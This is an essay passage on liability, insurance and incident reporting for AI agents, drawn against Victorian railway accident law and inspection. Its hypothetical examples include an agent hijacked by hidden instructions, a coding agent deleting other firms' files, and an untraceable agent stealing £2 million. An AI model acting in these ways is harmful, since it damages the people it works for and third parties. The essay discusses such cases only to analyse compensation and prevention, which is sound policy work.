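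Specialist firms have started to insure AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla arranged the first policies in the Lloyd's of London market for mistakes by AI chatbots. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that the policies cover legal fees and compensation when a customer sues. By January 2026, Armilla was offering up to $25 million of cover per organisation, including for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). The company also said that traditional insurers were retreating from AI. This fits the new exclusions, but it also promotes Armilla's product.

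Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a package that combines ordinary cyber cover with a separate AI policy. The AI policy pays for losses from causes such as a wrong answer or an AI agent's action when no cyberattack or similar event has occurred. This should reduce disputes between insurers over which must pay.

These products protect the company that buys them, so they help victims less than the 2018 Act does. A supplier whose records vanished would normally still have to show that the customer was legally liable. The chatbot policy also had a performance condition, and Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's mistake if the chatbot had performed well below expectations. A policy with this condition might pay nothing if an agent misdirected 4 payments in every 100,000, as the firm expected.

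### Designing a scheme for AI agents

Interface proposes insuring AI agents under a scheme modelled on vehicle insurance. Insurers would compensate victims promptly and then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. It also recommends that agents keep logs of their decisions.

A business that uses an agent should buy the insurance, as a van owner does. For private users, the deployer could buy it and add the cost to the subscription. Interface sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, which could help the insurers divide the bill afterwards, but the victim should not have to argue about an agent's level.

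Deciding which events should trigger a payment is harder. A collision is easy to recognise, but an AI agent can cost somebody money without doing anything wrong, for example by negotiating a lower price or winning a contract from a rival. Negligence law excludes many such losses by requiring proof of carelessness. A scheme without that test needs another limit, or businesses could claim compensation for losing to a competitor.

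One solution would be a list of covered events, such as injuring someone, damaging property, sending money to the wrong account, and deleting another person's data without permission. Agents will cause harms that are not on the list, so a regulator would have to add to it, much as Parliament added diseases in 1906. If a stranger hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the insurer should still pay the victim, and could then pursue the stranger or a deployer that had left the agent unprotected.

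The scheme would need a different definition of damage from the 2018 Act's, which covers death, injury and property damage but excludes property in the insured person's custody. The customer was holding the supplier's records, so the supplier would get nothing under that definition even if a court counted the records as property.

Covering every lost record in full would discourage businesses from keeping backups, as full strict liability would. If the scheme instead paid half of any financial loss, up to £100,000, the supplier would receive £100,000 of its £400,000 loss without proving carelessness, and could still sue for the other £300,000. Businesses with more valuable records could back them up or insure them separately. Deaths and injuries deserve full compensation, because people can't protect themselves against those losses by keeping backups.

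A minimum claim would save administrative costs, as the two-week rule did in 1897. But it would exclude people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, and they need the scheme most. If a faulty agent takes £100 from each of 4,000 people, the losses again total £400,000, but a £500 minimum would leave all of them unpaid. It would be better for the insurer to investigate the fault once and pay everyone affected.

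Premiums should depend on what an agent can do. An agent that drafts emails should cost less to insure than one that moves money. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC, a start-up that sets safety standards for agents, has auditors try to make them leak data or behave dangerously, and charges less to insure the safer ones.

The cap on payments would weaken this incentive. Making the coding agent ask before it deletes anything prevents an average of £400 in losses, but with a £100,000 cap the insurer saves only £100 of that, so it would not lower the premium by more than £100.

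Insurers also have little experience with AI harms. A motor insurer can study years of accidents, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one. But insurers can gather evidence on a new model quickly if deployers run thousands of copies and share their logs.

### When the same fault affects everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a £400,000 loss that the scheme covers in full. On average, there would be ten losses a year, costing £4 million, or £400 per business. If the scheme collects £800 a year from each business, it has £8 million, enough to cover twenty losses. If the losses are independent, it would run short only about once in 600 years.

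Now suppose that all the businesses use the same model, and the risk comes from a one-in-1,000 chance each year that an update makes every agent delete the wrong files. The average cost is still £4 million a year. But in the year of the faulty update, claims would total £4 billion, and the £8 million would give each victim £800.

In 1898 the Fabian Society similarly warned that making employers pay for accidents nobody could have prevented would be "a very serious matter the first time a big colliery explosion occurs". Under the Act, an explosion that killed ninety men with dependent families would have cost the mine's owner between £13,500 and £27,000. The society thought the state should bear such losses.

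Insurers usually protect themselves by buying cover from larger insurers, called reinsurers. This may be difficult for AI. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, published by Insurance Business, describes reinsurers struggling to keep pace. An insurer can also limit how many of its customers use the same model, although that is hard when a few companies supply most of the market.

Requiring deployers to release updates gradually would be more practical. If only 1% of the businesses received the faulty update before somebody noticed, the claims would be £40 million. That is still five times what the scheme holds, but a reinsurer might cover it.

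For anything larger, the government would probably have to promise to pay. It should charge for that promise, because otherwise taxpayers would subsidise risky agents, much as farmers once subsidised the railways.

### Could a fund cover the untraceable agent?

The operator who stole £2 million would not have bought insurance. Motor law has a similar problem with uninsured drivers, whose victims are compensated by the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Insurers fund the bureau, so the cost ultimately falls on insured drivers. The Department for Transport wrote in December 2025 that it was working with the bureau on cover for victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles.

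A levy on AI subscriptions could pay for a similar fund. Compensation for one £2 million theft a year, divided among a million business subscriptions, would add £2 to the annual cost of each. With 500 such thefts a year, the levy would be £1,000 per subscription. The fund would not deter thieves, and developers that publish their models' weights for free would pay nothing into it unless the law charged them separately.

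Deciding who qualified would also be difficult. Victims would have to show that an AI agent took their money, even though the operator had disappeared and perhaps deleted the agent. Someone who lost the same amount to a human hacker would get nothing. Opening the fund to all victims of untraced online theft would remove that unfairness, but would leave little reason to charge only AI users to fund it. Dishonest claimants could also move money between their own accounts and report it stolen.

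Banks already have to refund many payments that their customers did not authorise, so a fund for stolen money would matter most to people who kept their money elsewhere, for example in cryptocurrency. The case for a fund is much stronger when an untraceable agent injures or kills someone. Such claims should be rarer and harder to fake, and victims or their families may have no other source of compensation.

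## Whether liability or inspection made railways safer

Lord Campbell expected the 1846 Act to teach careless railway companies a lesson as well as compensate families. According to Hansard, he called it the most important bill since the one that repealed the Corn Laws. Six years earlier, Parliament had begun sending inspectors to find out why accidents happened.

### Inspectors who could only advise

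The UK's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required railway companies to report accidents to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. The Act also let the Board appoint railway inspectors, and it set penalties for false reports and for obstructing an inspector. From 1842 the Board could delay the opening of a line that an inspector thought unsafe. Once passengers were using the line, the Board could only write to the company.

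The inspector-general's advice seemed to work at first. In the eight months from August 1840, a train or engine ran into another ahead of it on the same line 17 times. In the next nine months, this happened five times. An official report of 1842, reproduced on The Peel Web, attributed much of the drop to his advice on fixed signals, better tail-lamps and proper timetables for goods trains.

A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the officials were judging their own work, and companies had other reasons to take care in those months, including the £2,000 deodand at Harrow. According to the report, the officials themselves thought that prosecuting engine-drivers had helped.

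Inspectors also made mistakes. In June 1846 the inspector-general approved the bridges and earthworks between Edinburgh and Berwick, but heavy rain put nineteen miles of the line out of use that September. In 1849 another inspector refused to pass a viaduct at Torksey, in Lincolnshire, because he distrusted its new tubular design. Leading engineers said he was wrong, and the inspectorate eventually approved the viaduct unaltered. The Board later said its inspectors' duty was to check new designs against established precautions, which was of limited use when a design was new.

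### Why companies preferred to pay damages

By the 1860s inspectors were pressing companies to adopt block working, in which a signalman held each train until the next station telegraphed that the line was clear. Under the older system, he let a train go a few minutes after the one before it, without knowing whether that train had stopped further along the line.

The inspector William Yolland wrote in an 1864 report to the Board of Trade that, even if everybody obeyed the rules, following trains could collide under the older system of time intervals, but not under block working. A royal train to Ascot had recently run four minutes behind another train. According to Hansard, the minister responsible told MPs that the Board had no legal authority over such arrangements.

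Yolland thought the companies treated safety as a commercial matter and would rather risk killing passengers and paying "heavy compensations" than accept the certain cost of a better system.

That choice could save a company money even when it was bad for everyone else, because damages covered only part of the harm. Suppose block working costs a company £10,000 a year and prevents £15,000 of harm, of which £6,000 would fall on passengers who would win damages and £9,000 on workers and others who would get nothing. The company saves £4,000 by not adopting block working.

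The collision at Walton Junction, near Warrington, in June 1867 is harder to explain. Eight people died at a junction where an inspector had urged improvements after a fatal accident in 1862. Yolland said that spending a small sum would have prevented the collision and saved the company a very large sum in compensation. A company that responded to the threat of damages should have spent the money. Perhaps its managers thought a second accident unlikely, or expected not to be blamed for it. The only person then facing punishment was a signalman with thirty years' service, who was about to stand trial for manslaughter.

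When an MP asked for stronger powers, the minister Stephen Cave replied that such powers would shift responsibility from the companies to the government. He thought inspectors already had influence through the courts, since a jury could hardly overlook a company's deliberate neglect of their advice (Hansard). An inspector's report could help an injured passenger prove negligence, but that prospect had not persuaded the company to act at Walton Junction.

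Cave's worry about responsibility had some basis. According to an MP's question in 1875, an inquest jury blamed the Board of Trade for a death at Bathampton, for letting the Great Western carry passengers over altered track for a year without an inspection (Hansard). Joseph Chamberlain, who ran the Board after the Tay Bridge disaster, warned against replacing an engineer's real responsibility with the "unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office" (quoted in Warburton, *The Railway Inspectorate*).

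Viscount Bury told the Lords in 1877 that Lord Campbell's Act rested on the same principle, and that compelling companies to use a particular device would stop anyone from improving it (Hansard). He also thought continuous brakes, which act along the whole train, would be dangerous because drivers would rely on them and brake too late.

### The Armagh accident

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday-school excursion train carrying about 940 people stalled near the top of a steep hill outside Armagh, in Ireland. The train had continuous brakes, but they worked only while connected to the engine and released if the train divided.

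The railway's chief clerk, James Elliott, decided to take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. After the crew uncoupled the ten, only the handbrake in the rear van and some stones under the wheels held them on the hill. The front part rolled back slightly as it started and nudged the rear vehicles over the stones. They ran about a mile and a half downhill into the next train, which had left Armagh after the usual twenty-minute wait. About 80 people died.

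Inspectors had for years recommended automatic brakes and block working, either of which would probably have prevented the collision. Automatic brakes come on when a train divides, and block working would have kept the second train at Armagh. In 1878 an inspector had told the company that automatic brakes would have prevented an earlier collision between two parts of a divided train.

The inquest jury found six people culpably negligent, apparently none of them senior managers. Prosecutors tried Elliott twice. The first jury could not agree and the second acquitted him.

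The UK Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* without waiting for the trials. The Act became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the accident. It let the Board order any passenger railway to adopt block working, automatic continuous brakes, and interlocking, a mechanism that stops a signalman from setting points and signals that conflict. The Board had to hear from the company first, and the company could borrow to pay for the work.

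The Act specified what a brake had to do, such as apply itself if its connection failed, but did not name a make. That partly met Bury's objection, because engineers could still invent a better brake.

Many English companies had already fitted these brakes. When the accident happened, 18% of passenger vehicles in England had no continuous brake and 22% had one that was not automatic, so apparently about 60% had automatic continuous brakes. In all of Ireland, one engine and six vehicles had them. Bereaved families could sue in both countries, so liability alone cannot explain the difference. Liability may still have had more effect in England, where busier lines faced more potential claims.

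The historian Jack Simmons wrote that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking ceased in Britain once the companies had complied. This is good evidence that compulsion worked on the companies that had held out, though it covers only one kind of accident.

### Counting the dead

Passengers were fairly safe by the 1870s. Bury's figures for 1872 to 1875 show 155 passengers killed in train accidents in 1,863 million journeys, or about one death per 12 million journeys. The figures exclude passengers whose deaths the companies blamed on the passengers' own carelessness, a group that made up 19 of the 27 passengers killed in 1856. Without a comparable earlier rate, we can't tell from these figures whether the risk had fallen since Campbell's Act.

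The figures for workers are much less reliable. The next table combines figures from the 1842 report, the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856, Esbester's *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (2006) for 1899, and Warburton for the 1920s.

| Year | Workers reported killed | Workers reported injured | Injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
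| 1841 | 28 | 36 | 1.3 |
| 1856 | 142 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 1899 | 582 | 15,584 | 27 |
| 1920 | 372 | 4,407 | 12 |
| 1926 | 181 | 2,970 | 16 |

Railway work in 1856 must have injured at least as many men as it killed. At the 1899 ratio of injuries to deaths, 142 deaths would mean about 3,800 injuries. This estimate is rough because a change in the definition of an accident in 1895 brought more injuries into the returns, but the companies plainly left out most of the injuries in 1856.

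Early railway regulation was mainly about public danger. According to the 1842 report, the Board had not asked for returns of accidents that endangered only staff. Esbester explains that some companies made no returns, and others seem to have thought that they had to report only injuries to passengers. In 1868 an engine-driver died when his train, which was carrying no passengers, ran into a siding. A peer complained that the company had no duty to report the death, though it would have had to report a passenger's (Hansard). The Board heard about the accident anyway and sent an inspector.

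The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* closed this gap by requiring companies to report any accident in working a railway that killed or injured "any person whomsoever". They also had to report every collision involving a passenger train, even if nobody was hurt. Inspectors could question staff and demand documents, and the Board had to publish their reports. But the maximum penalty for failing to report an accident was £20, so concealing one could still be cheap.

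A rise in recorded injuries after 1871 may therefore mean only that companies reported more of them. Deaths are harder to hide, and the death rate among railway workers fell. The railways employed somewhat over half a million people in 1899, so roughly one worker in 1,000 died that year, compared with about one in 2,060 in 1920 and one in 3,800 in 1926. The 1926 rate may make the railways look safer than they were, since the General Strike and a long coal stoppage reduced traffic that year. The figures for the three years may also not cover exactly the same kinds of accident.

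### Can the effects be separated?

If the risk to workers did fall after 1899, several changes could explain it. In 1898, employers had started paying compensation without proof of fault. The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900* let the Board make safety rules for dangerous railway jobs, and these eventually covered the lighting of sidings and brake levers on both sides of wagons, among other things. In 1913, the companies began a "Safety First" campaign, which Esbester describes as an attempt to avoid more legislation. These changes came too close together for national totals to show how much each contributed.

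Comparing passengers with workers also does not show whether liability or inspection made railways safer. Passengers could sue and were safer, but they also faced less danger because they sat in carriages while workers stepped between moving wagons.

American states provide a better test of liability, because they replaced negligence claims with workers' compensation at different times. The economist James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after the change, but Price Fishback (1987) found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose.

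Both results could be right. A factory owner could fence a machine and supervise the people using it, so making the owner pay produced safer factories. Coal miners worked far apart, often with little supervision, and were paid by the ton. Much of their safety depended on how carefully they propped up the roof, and reliable compensation may have led some to take more risks to dig more coal. Employers may also have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to watch every miner.

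These studies compare one liability rule with another, so they do not show whether inspection works better than either. They suggest that liability prevents more accidents when it falls on the party best able to prevent them. A pedestrian can do little about a van's driving software, so the van case is more like the factory. The case of the deleted records is somewhat like the mine, because the supplier could have kept a backup.

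### What an investigator could find out

On 9 May 1864 a locomotive boiler exploded at Bishop's Road station in London. The explosion badly hurt a brakesman and a passenger in a passing train. One fragment flew 127 yards and cut a piece out of a cabman's hat.

Henry Tyler, the inspector, found that corrosion had eaten a groove into a plate along one of the boiler's seams. He had investigated six other explosions with the same cause in three years, two of them in the same month. The seven boilers belonged to five companies. Tyler warned that many of the country's 6,500 locomotives had the same weakness to some degree, and recommended a pressure test and a full internal examination at least every three years.

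A claim by the injured passenger might have shown that the company should have replaced the plate, but the passenger had no reason to examine other companies' boilers. The cabman had hardly any claim because he lost only part of a hat, although his narrow escape was as much a warning as a death would have been.

A lawsuit can also end without revealing every cause of an accident. In 1856 inspectors investigated 71 accidents. Carelessness by junior staff contributed to 27 but was the only cause of six. Missing or poor signals contributed to 15, and a lack of brakes to seven. A passenger who could prove that a signalman had been careless did not have to show that the company had also given him bad equipment, because the company had to pay for his mistake anyway.

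An investigator of AI accidents would have similar advantages. Suppose an update makes a coding agent delete the wrong files at 1,000 firms. Backups save 950 of them from serious loss. Of the other 50, five sue and four of those settle confidentially, so a court hears only one case. An investigator who receives every report would learn of all 1,000 deletions, and may notice the pattern after the first ten.

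The investigator could also compare the model's mistakes with those of other companies' agents. The investigator would need expert staff and a legal power to demand logs, like the power the 1871 Act gave inspectors to demand a railway's books.

A safety rule can work where damages do not. With a one-in-four chance of having to pay for a death, the delivery van's owner values the £100 sensor at only £75. If the law requires the sensor, and officials check one van in ten and fine owners £1,500 when it is missing, going without it costs an average of £150 in fines, so the owner buys it. The rule would also influence a small firm that could pay the fine but not £600,000 in damages.

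The regulator has to choose the right rule, however. Requiring a £500 sensor that prevents only £300 of harm would waste £200 on every van. An owner who instead had to pay for the harm would not buy the sensor.

### Duties to report AI incidents

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest AI models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures somebody. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

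In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. They must normally do so within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

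Like the railway returns of 1841, reports made under these duties would cover the accidents that most alarmed the public and leave out much of the routine harm. The deleted records would probably not count under SB 53, which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and an agent that tidies files is not usually a high-risk system in the EU. The operator of the untraceable agent would report nothing, and the developer might never hear of the theft.

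A better duty would cover any agent that injures someone, causes a large financial loss, or takes a serious action without permission, even if somebody reverses it in time. The last group matters because it will probably be much bigger than the others.

Companies may hide incidents if they expect claimants to use the reports against them. Keeping the reports out of court could reduce this problem, but victims would lose evidence they badly need. It would be better to let victims use the facts and make concealment cost companies more than disclosure, which a £20 penalty could not do.

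### Should obeying a safety rule defeat a claim?

Victorian judges mostly argued about the opposite question, whether someone hurt by a breach of a safety law could sue because of the breach alone. Lord Campbell, by then chief justice, held that they could in *Couch v Steel* (1854), where a sailor had fallen ill on a ship that did not carry the medicines the law required. The law already set a penalty for the offence, but Campbell ruled that the sailor could still sue.

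Later judges retreated, partly because they feared that such claims would greatly extend liability and let people avoid proving negligence. They made an exception for workers, as in *Groves v Lord Wimborne* (1898), where a boy who had lost an arm in unfenced machinery could sue his employer for breaking the Factory Acts. But in 1923 the Court of Appeal rejected a road user's claim over a lorry whose defective axle breached safety regulations, because the lorry's owner had not been careless.

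A breach of a rule can support a claim only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. Likewise, a developer that files an incident report late should pay a penalty, but should not owe damages for an accident that an earlier report could not have prevented.

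Obeying the rules has generally given companies only limited protection from liability. A government officer had approved the Brighton line before Dr Carpue's accident, but the jury still found the company negligent. Even Parliament's permission to run locomotives did not excuse a railway that used them carelessly.

If complying with regulation were a complete defence, liability would give AI developers no reason to do more than the rules require, though developers could reasonably object that they need to know in advance what the law expects and that a regulator may understand a model better than a judge. Suppose a coding agent passes every required test, and the developer later learns from its logs that the agent sometimes deletes other firms' files. If passing the tests defeated all claims, the developer could leave the fault alone until the regulator wrote a new test.

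A court should treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and give it more weight when the regulator has considered the particular danger and the developer has disclosed everything it knew. Compliance should be a full defence to negligence only when the rule left the developer no safer lawful choice. It should make no difference under strict liability.
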